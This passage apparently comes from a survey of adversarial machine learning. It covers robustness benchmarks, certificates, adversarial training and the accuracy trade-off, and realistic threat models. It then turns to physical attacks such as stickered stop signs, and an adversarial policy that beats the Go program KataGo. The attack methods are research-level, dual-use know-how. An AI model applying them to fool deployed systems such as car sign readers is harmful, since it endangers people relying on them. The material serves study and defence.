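RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes models with zero gradients, random elements or a search procedure that runs during classification, because no standard attack measures them reliably. Croce and colleagues accept that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard. They also invite outsiders to attack the listed models in other ways, and publish the lowest accuracy found for each model. This makes the scores comparable and much harder to inflate, but they remain upper limits on the models' true robustness.

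### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given size can change the network's classification of a particular image. One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how fast the network's class scores can change as the image changes. Suppose that moving an image by any distance can change each score by at most that distance, and that the highest score exceeds the second highest by 0.6. A perturbation smaller than 0.3 can lower the highest score by less than 0.3 and raise any other score by less than 0.3, so the classification stays the same.

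Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise and gives the most common answer. If a share p of the copies get that answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation with ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the answer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 96%, the guaranteed distance is 0.44. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because p is estimated from a sample of noisy copies.

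Counting the correctly labelled images that have a certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, 93.32% of images were certified and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true value lies between them. The two limits are seldom so close, because certificates often greatly underestimate the robustness of networks that were not designed for them. Training for certificates can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026), a network trained for certificates against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value labelled only 35.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 84.2% for an adversarially trained network of the same design.

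### Robust accuracy is still an average

Robust accuracy uses the worst perturbation of each image but averages over the images. You can't tell from a score of 50% which half of the images fail, or whether they fail only at the full perturbation budget or after a change a tenth as large. Every image in a rare class could fail with little effect on the score.

Jung and Szyller looked for the weak spots that this average conceals:

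1. They picked 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing those that a reference network seemed closest to misclassifying under attack.
2. They gave each one the wrong label that the reference network found most plausible, without changing the image.
3. They trained a new network adversarially on the whole set and checked which of the wrong labels it had learned.
4. They attacked those planted images, within the usual budget of 8/255, to make the network return to the original label.

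The network learned 67.4% of the planted wrong labels, and the attack reversed 91.1% of these. An ordinary attack on correctly labelled test images succeeded only 36.8% of the time. Half the allowed perturbation was enough to revert 61% of the planted images. Two variants of adversarial training, MART and TRADES, had similar robust accuracy (52.7% and 49.8%), but attacks on planted images succeeded 88.6% of the time against MART and 64.3% against TRADES.

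The 91.1% figure does not mean that ordinary images are at nearly that much risk, because a planted picture of a cat labelled "dog" still looks like a cat. The attacker is pushing the network towards the answer that the rest of its training supports. Even when Jung and Szyller chose the images and wrong labels at random for TRADES, 52% reverted, compared with 39% for an ordinary attack. The audit gives stronger evidence that robustness varies greatly between images than it does about how fragile the weakest ordinary images are.

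Certificates were more reliable. With randomised smoothing, no attack succeeded within the guaranteed distance, which averaged 0.449 for regular images and 0.061 for planted ones. The certificates therefore did not overstate the network's robustness on the planted images, where it was weak.

### Robustness under one norm

A robust accuracy figure also applies to only one way of measuring perturbations. Suppose a network has been trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, or 0.031, per pixel value. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 can change a single value by 0.5, 16 times the largest change the network met in training. Athalye and colleagues had already cautioned that training on ℓ∞ attacks gives only limited protection under other norms.

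In April 2026, Talluri's *AUTO-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ∞ section of RobustBench under several norms. Their robust accuracy averaged over these norms was 12.3 points lower than under ℓ∞ alone. Under the worst norm for each model, it was 23.5 points lower. Accuracy was consistently lowest under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to the image.

The direction of this result is unsurprising, but the exact numbers depend on the budgets. There is no natural way to equate an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 with an ℓ1 budget of 10, and allowing smaller ℓ1 changes would produce a smaller drop. The study is also the work of a single researcher. It shows that "75% robust" is incomplete without a norm and a budget. Whether real attackers stay within such limits is a further question.

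### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training survived the tests that broke so many other defences. Its modern form, which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats training as a contest between the network and an attacker:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker chooses the perturbation δ that makes the loss L as large as possible, and training chooses the weights θ that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so a typical method for CIFAR-10 approximates it:

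1. Start from a small random perturbation of each training image.
2. Change every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then bring any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit.
3. Repeat the second step ten times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and go on to the next group of images.

This procedure, called projected gradient descent, is a stronger attack than the one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues used in training, but it makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 47.0%, which AutoAttack reduced only to 44.0%. However, the network was 87.1% accurate on unaltered images, while ordinary networks could reach about 95%.

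### The argument that robustness conflicts with accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues argued that this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. They built a task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which each example has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean η times the correct label and variance 1.

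The weak features work like Goh's ensembles. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and η is 0.03. One alone predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can cut the average's accuracy to 0.1%. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

A better classifier cannot avoid this conflict. Any classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong in 1% of cases. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so even if all the classifier's errors are among these, it must get at least 80% of them right by following the weak features. When the strong feature is right, an attacker can shift the weak features until they look like those of the other class. The result is indistinguishable from an example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier gives the other class's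 label at least 80% of the time. It is right in at most 20% of these cases, which make up 95% of the total, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%.

In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most e, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attacker. More data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because it comes from the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that ordinary networks similarly gain accuracy on photographs from brittle features that people ignore. They also found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images, but the benefit faded as they added more.

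### The reply that the classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that image benchmarks do not resemble this task. Its two classes overlap, so some inputs could belong to either. Yang and colleagues measured how close images of different classes come in four benchmarks, using the ℓ∞ norm. (Restricted ImageNet is a version with fewer classes.)

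| Benchmark | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few noisy or duplicate images. In every row, the distances are more than twice the budget. If that held for all possible images, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier gives it the same label.

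The proof is sound, but the measurements are weaker support than they seem. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 requires only that one of an image's 3,072 values differ by 54 brightness steps, and almost any two photographs differ by that much. A larger collection might contain closer pairs. The classifier in the proof also needs to know every possible member of each class, whereas a real one has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cautions against concluding that a program can learn a robust classifier from data just because one exists. It supports this with a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can easily learn a perfectly accurate one.

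Yang and colleagues blamed current training methods for the loss of accuracy, and their experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network resisted attack on 93.5% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap. On SVHN, it raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and its ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. A normally trained network with dropout reached 96.7% ordinary accuracy, so some of the loss remained.

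### The price in July 2026

Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. The table gives the most robust model in each category, with accuracy in percent. The last column gives the average accuracy gap, in percentage points, between robust models and ordinary models of exactly the same design. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

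| Benchmark and budget | Unaltered images | Under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Average gap, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.5 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.28 | 99.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.78 | 96.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.12 | 91.0 | 8.5 |

The newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 dated from 2024, so progress on this measure seems to have slowed.

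On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the leading robust model makes nearly 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary one, 6.4% against 0.5%. Part of this difference comes from the ordinary model's better design. Ordinary Wide ResNets, the same general type of network as the robust leader, misclassify about 4% to 5% of the images. Whether robustness is worth the extra errors depends partly on how often an attacker is present.

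These results do not settle the dispute between Tsipras and Yang. Tsipras and colleagues would expect a loss of accuracy to persist after years of work, but so would Yang and colleagues, for as long as robust training generalises poorly. The history of the CIFAR-10 benchmark is evidence against a strict trade-off at the levels reached so far. Between Madry and colleagues' network and the current leader, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.3% under attack and from 87.1% to 93.6% on unaltered images.

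### Scale, and a limit set by the images

Larger models and more training data improve robustness, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so these simple trends do not fully separate the two effects. DINOv2, one of the most robust model families, was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of those used for some other models. The attacks were coloured masks, noise, style changes and similar alterations. They had no size limit and did not use the gradient, so the results are weak evidence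 about robustness to the worst perturbation within a small size limit.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied that case on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of many sizes adversarially on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula to the loss:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

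N is the number of adjustable settings in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms but does not change E. Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose efficient combinations of size and data, and their best network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula also predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90%, however large the network. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. These predictions extrapolate far beyond any network they trained, and a better method could change the constants.

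To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. They labeled about 64% of them correctly on average. If people would correctly label all the attacked images that the network got right, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The estimate depends on that assumption and on three people who knew the purpose of the study. The perturbations also targeted the network, so the estimate does not measure how well people would withstand an attack designed for them.

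Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. Gaziv and colleagues had found the same effect with larger perturbations from adversarially trained networks. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for humans rose to 96.5%.

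The usual budget of 8/255 is therefore large enough to change the correct label of some CIFAR-10 images. If competence means succeeding wherever a capable person does, perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would count against a model's competence. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would score 100%, but only by still answering "horse" when the attacked picture no longer looks like a horse to anyone.

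## Realistic threat models and the fairness of worst-case tests

The limit of 8/255 per pixel value is a research convention that a real attacker has no reason to respect. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues criticised the field for designing defences around such limits. They counted more than fifty papers that followed what they called the standard rules, under which an attacker receives a random image from the dataset, may change it by at most ε under some norm, and wins if the model mislabels it. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but only a few mentioned a real system under threat, and almost none discussed one at length.

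### What an attacker can change

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Some attackers want a particular wrong answer, while others are satisfied with any error. In a white-box attack they know everything about the model, and in a black-box attack they can at most submit inputs and see the answers. Gilmer and colleagues described five degrees of freedom in what an attacker may submit:

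| Type of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input so slightly that people cannot tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks real to a person | Getting past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
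| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who watch a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates already use tricks such as filming a television screen. A spammer who hides an advertisement in a picture designs the whole picture from scratch, so there is no original to measure a perturbation against.

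The standard rules also require the defender to commit first to a model that must withstand every attack anyone later invents. Many real contests go on for years, and the defender can respond to new attacks. If the attackers' method does not depend on the model, the defender can collect some of their inputs and train on them.

### The missing case for invisible changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would need to make changes that people cannot detect, and found none. A subtle change may help an attacker deny responsibility or escape notice for longer, but an obvious change can often succeed too.

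The most common example in the papers was an altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car drive through a junction. An attacker can instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack signs they should have, so a car has to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker.

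Other examples had similar problems. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can spray the number plate with a coating that overexposes the photograph. Patterned glasses that fool only a camera are of little use to an impostor who also has to get past a guard.

Even if someone found a case that required an invisible change, the usual norms would be a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most pictures it is a large change under any of these norms.

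Goodfellow helped to write this critique, although his own work had made small perturbations popular. He and his colleagues had meant them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. They had hoped that the solutions would also work on other problems, but the best ones mostly have not. Gilmer and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network by Madry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules. They changed only background pixels more than two steps from the ink, but by any amount. The digits were still easy to read, but the network got all of them wrong.

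### The test set attack

In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. This works against any model with a test error above zero, and a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images makes it easier.

The leading robust CIFAR-10 model is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images, and the best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate. An attacker would need to try about 16 of these images on average to find an error in the robust model and about 200 to find one in the ordinary model. In ten attempts, the attacker would have a 48% chance of finding an error in the robust model and a 5% chance in the ordinary one.

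Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, posted its mistakes on Twitter for fun. The objects it misjudged included a granola bar and a traffic cone. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a post on the software engineering blog Modern Descartes, concluded that a company should worry about "an army of internet trolls" before a sophisticated attacker.

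However, the test set attack suits only an attacker who does not care which input gets through. A spammer can keep trying new versions of an advertisement, but a pirate who wants to stream a particular boxing match cannot replace it with a different video that the filter happens to miss. A website can also ban an account after its first prohibited upload, which makes 200 attempts difficult.

### Goodfellow's dissent

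Most of the authors thought that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the input space. Goodfellow disagreed in a separate subsection of the same paper, arguing that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. In ordinary use, the relevant measure is how often the model receives an input that it gets wrong. Security also depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, whether the error is repeatable, and whether it transfers to other models.

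His example was the fast gradient sign method. The altered image it produces is a single point with no volume in the space of possible images, so a random search would practically never find it, but most undefended models will very probably misclassify it.

Test error alone is not enough to judge a model's security, because an attacker who can calculate a change that makes the model misclassify any chosen image does not need to try many images until one fails. But calculating that change requires the model's gradient, or a similar model from which attacks transfer. An attacker with neither may find the model's ordinary mistakes easier to exploit, so whether worst-case tests are fair depends partly on what real attackers can do.

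### Altered stop signs and a printed turtle

If attacks worked only on image files, an attacker would need access to the computer. Researchers therefore tried to make physical objects that fool a model through a camera. This is difficult because a perturbation of a few brightness steps may be too faint for the camera to record, and the object's appearance changes with distance, angle and light.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers for a stop sign that would work under many conditions. They collected photographs x of the sign from different distances and angles, added artificial variations, and searched for one perturbation δ that worked well across all of them:

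$$\min_\delta\;\lambda\|M\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[J\big(f(x+T_x(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

The mask M confines the change to a few patches on the sign, and the first term keeps the change small. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the average loss on the wrong label y\*, after T has fitted the stickers to the view in each photograph. The researchers shaped the patches like graffiti so passers-by would see them without becoming suspicious.

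Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier give a wrong label they had chosen. It gave that label in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But the researchers had built the classifier themselves, and they cropped each image to the sign before classifying it.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the same idea of averaging over many views to produce the first 3D-printed adversarial objects. The best known is a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles.

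A car needs a detector, which finds objects in a scene and then labels them, because no one crops the picture for it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors on the photographs and videos of the altered signs. Both recognised these signs about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers argued that close cropping had removed most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector's own boxes are less precise, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place within the box each time. Lu, Sibai and colleagues wrote there was no evidence that anyone could make a physical object to fool a detector.

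Two months later, three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, including with physical objects, although they needed large perturbations. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system on the road.

In the broadest test of real cars, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign from a car. They designed the stickers with two publicly available detectors and tested them on four recent car models from popular brands, some of which read stop signs and some speed limits. Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, both against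 the same car's recognition of stop signs. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the difference. Three of the cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it had been hidden for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten independent moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, it hides the sign on only 35% of drives. An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there has to work only once, so one that succeeds half the time at each moment would succeed on 99.9% of drives over the same ten moments.

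However, the vulnerable car was one that remembered stop signs, and the car without such a memory resisted all six attacks, so memory does not explain which car was vulnerable. Poor transfer between models seems at least as likely to explain why attacks failed.

The physical attacks show that adversarial examples can survive changes of viewpoint and sometimes fool commercial products. They do not show a realistic situation in which an attacker needs invisible changes, because the stickers are plainly visible, and knocking down the sign would still be easier and more reliable. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes a less conspicuous attack that puts small dots on the camera's lens, but anyone who can reach the lens can also cover it.

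### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples in the records of a security company. Its detector used several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 of the hundreds of thousands of pages it examined. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion.

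The attackers used simple tricks. They blurred the logo on 23 pages, cropped images on 20, left out the company's name on 16, and misspelt words such as "password" on some. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that any of this came from gradient calculations, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their sample contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would not include pages that the detector misclassified with high confidence.

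A commercial model is also rarely the only obstacle an attacker faces. Facebook's spam protection has four layers, which check in turn whether a program is controlling the account, whether the account is genuine, whether its behaviour looks normal, and finally what the post contains. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. The first layer also stops attackers from quickly sending the thousands of test inputs that many black-box attacks require.

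More recent papers have added little direct evidence about attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others when it states that there is still no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It considers blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, the most practical attack. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) note that an altered image may have to survive compression, avoid automatic detection and look normal to people. They found that existing black-box methods tend to achieve one of these at the expense of the others.

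The attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses the gradient to choose promising changes. The paper assumes that an attacker without gradients would instead try random changes and keep the best ones. If so, hiding the gradient slows attacks but does not prevent them.

The evidence supports Gilmer and colleagues' description of attackers, at least for phishing. The description is weaker as a prediction, because attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources. According to a security executive quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, the engineering needed to produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature takes more resources than the optimisation. If software makes that engineering easier, attackers may change their methods.

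### How common attackers must be

Goodfellow thought it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He recommended choosing a model for the conditions it will actually face. Suppose a share q of all inputs comes from an attacker. A model with clean accuracy A and robust accuracy R then gets (1 − q)A + qR of its inputs right. A robust model does better than an ordinary one if

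$$q>\frac{A_{\text{ord}}-A_{\text{rob}}}{(A_{\text{ord}}-A_{\text{rob}})+(R_{\text{rob}}-R_{\text{ord}})}$$

The numerator is the accuracy the robust model loses on ordinary inputs, and the second bracket in the denominator is the accuracy it gains under attack.

In Bunzel's comparison, the leading robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. If the ordinary model gets every attacked input wrong, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3%, of inputs are attacked. This threshold is higher for the leading robust models on harder benchmarks, at about 16% for ImageNet and 32% for CIFAR-100.

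Gilmer and colleagues give an almost identical threshold of 7.1% for an ImageNet model. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained this model adversarially in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, adding a penalty for differences between its class scores for an image and for the attacked version. It was 72% accurate on unaltered images and 27.9% accurate under attack, compared with 0.7% under attack for an undefended model. The 7.1% threshold implies that the undefended model was only about two percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. The ImageNet model's ratio of accuracy lost to robustness gained was nearly the same as the CIFAR-10 model's, though both changes were smaller.

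The older figure did not hold up well. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the publicly released version of the defence with up to 1,000 small steps, compared with at most ten in the original evaluation. The defended model's accuracy fell to 0.6%. If the undefended model got nothing right under the same attack, the threshold would rise from 7.1% to about 78%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models.

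The calculation depends on several other assumptions:

- **Every error costs the same.** If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls from 7.3% to 0.8%.
- **The attacker stays within the budget and uses an attack as strong as the one in the evaluation.** If larger changes defeat both models completely, the robust model is never worth its cost. If a weaker attack leaves the ordinary model 50% accurate and the robust one 85%, the threshold rises to about 14%.
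- **The share of attacks does not depend on the model.** In reality, a model that is easy to fool may attract more attackers.

A threshold of 7% is low for a spam filter, which faces attackers constantly, and very high for a system that reads road signs. The phishing study found 100 possible evasions in half of the uncertain pages, which suggests about 200 in all, or at most around 0.1% of the pages examined. The true share could be higher because of the gap in the sample. Whatever the share, the robust accuracy of 75.28% would not apply to these attackers, because they blurred and cropped images instead of making small changes to every pixel.

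### Worst-case inputs as a security standard

Whether a worst-case test is fair depends on its purpose. For security, the main argument for it is that an attacker needs only one weakness and can search for it. A defence that withstands the worst change in a given set also withstands any weaker attacker limited to that set. Designers are poor judges of which weaknesses an attacker will find, as Athalye and colleagues showed when they broke defences from a single conference. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can rule out more powerful attackers in the future.

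The weakness of the argument is its reliance on "the same set of changes". Kannan and colleagues called the norm limit a simplification that makes benchmarks easier, and expected realistic attackers to use changes that norms describe badly. For example, a model can withstand every perturbation within a norm limit of 8/255 and still fail on a cropped logo. Go avoids this problem because its rules define exactly which moves an opponent may make.

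Defending against the worst case is also rarely worth unlimited effort. A determined attacker with enough resources can get past almost any defence, so Apruzzese and colleagues describe the purpose of security as increasing the resources an attack requires. A statistical malware detector that an expert can fool may still be useful if it stops the known malware that less skilled attackers use.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest a more modest test for image classifiers. Researchers would list kinds of change that preserve an image's content, such as rotations or added lines, then train the model on some kinds and test it on the others. This would show whether a defence works on changes its designers had not prepared for, without requiring researchers to find the worst perturbation. It would not guarantee safety against a clever attacker.

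### Worst-case inputs as proof that a failure exists

In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Olsson distinguished whether adversarial examples are an unsolved research problem from whether anyone will use them in an attack. A single worst-case input can prove that a kind of failure exists, even if no attacker would use it. Carlini makes a similar point in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, about a picture of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole". He says that nobody will attack anything this way, but that the picture points to something fundamental about how machine-learning models behave.

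Such failures can matter without an attacker because, as Olsson notes, the search for errors need not be deliberate. A company that tests thousands of inputs and keeps those that earn the most clicks may be selecting for a model's mistakes. Engineers who let a program search for the design that a model rates most highly may end up with one that the model has badly overrated. In both cases, errors that were extremely rare among random inputs become common among the selected ones.

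Proving that a failure exists does not show how often it happens or how much harm it does. Such proofs also become less informative with repetition, since another misclassified cat from a similar network would add little. In slides from a talk on attacks that matter, Carlini (2021) said he did not care whether a defence was robust: "I care that we learn something new."

### Worst-case inputs as a test of what a model learned

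A search for inputs that cause errors can find pictures on which two equally accurate rules disagree, and so show which rule a model follows. Small perturbations are useful for this even if no attacker needs them, because when a change is small enough, researchers can assume the correct label is unchanged without having anyone check the picture.

An effective attack can be a poor test of what a model has learned. A stop sign lying on the ground defeats a detector completely, but the failure shows nothing about what the detector learned, because there is no upright sign to recognise. Putting a few stickers on an upright sign is a less reliable attack but a much better test, because the red octagon and the word "STOP" are still visible. A model that reads the stickered sign as a speed limit must have given other evidence too much weight.

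The main objection to worst-case tests is that any finite system fails somewhere. A model has limited adjustable settings and training examples, so a long enough search will probably find an error. Gilmer and colleagues note that people and hand-written programs can also be fooled. If every system fails a worst-case test, the test cannot distinguish a competent system from an incompetent one.

This is a strong objection to a pass-or-fail test. It is weaker if researchers also measure how much they had to change the input, how long they had to search, and whether the evidence for the correct answer was still visible. Goodfellow's criteria for security also help. An error that recurs on many images and in separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident of one network's limited capacity. An error that takes a long search to find and appears on a single image may be no worse than a person's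 occasional slip.

By these measures, the quadratic network that learned to separate two spheres did well, because finding its very rare errors took a search along the gradient. The adversarially trained MNIST network did badly on a much easier test. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line across each digit at a random angle and tried new random angles until the network made a mistake. This took a median of six attempts and used no gradient or other knowledge of the network.

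## Go programs and language models under adversarial testing

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so nobody has to judge whether a program has failed. Go also avoids two common disputes about adversarial images, over whether an altered picture still deserves its old label and whether a real attacker would need the change to be invisible.

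Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These adversaries win almost every game against KataGo using only legal moves, but they can lose to amateurs.

### How the attack works

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves for a position and estimates the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and its size is measured in "visits" per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits.

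The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights or gradients. They trained an adversary as follows:

1. They started with a network that had random weights, which encouraged it to explore unusual strategies.
2. They had it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
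3. During the adversary's search, they used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent plays as it does.
4. They began with an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one, or allowed more search, whenever the adversary was winning often enough.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by exploiting something close to a technicality. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while a few stray stones still kept most of KataGo's territory from counting. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

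Training against this protected version produced a second adversary with a different strategy. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

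| KataGo's search | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The rule against early passing applied in the first two rows. Without that rule, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. More search helps KataGo, but it still lost most games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

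Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo but is not a stronger Go player in general, since amateurs beat it and KataGo beats professionals.

### A person can use the same weakness

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone.

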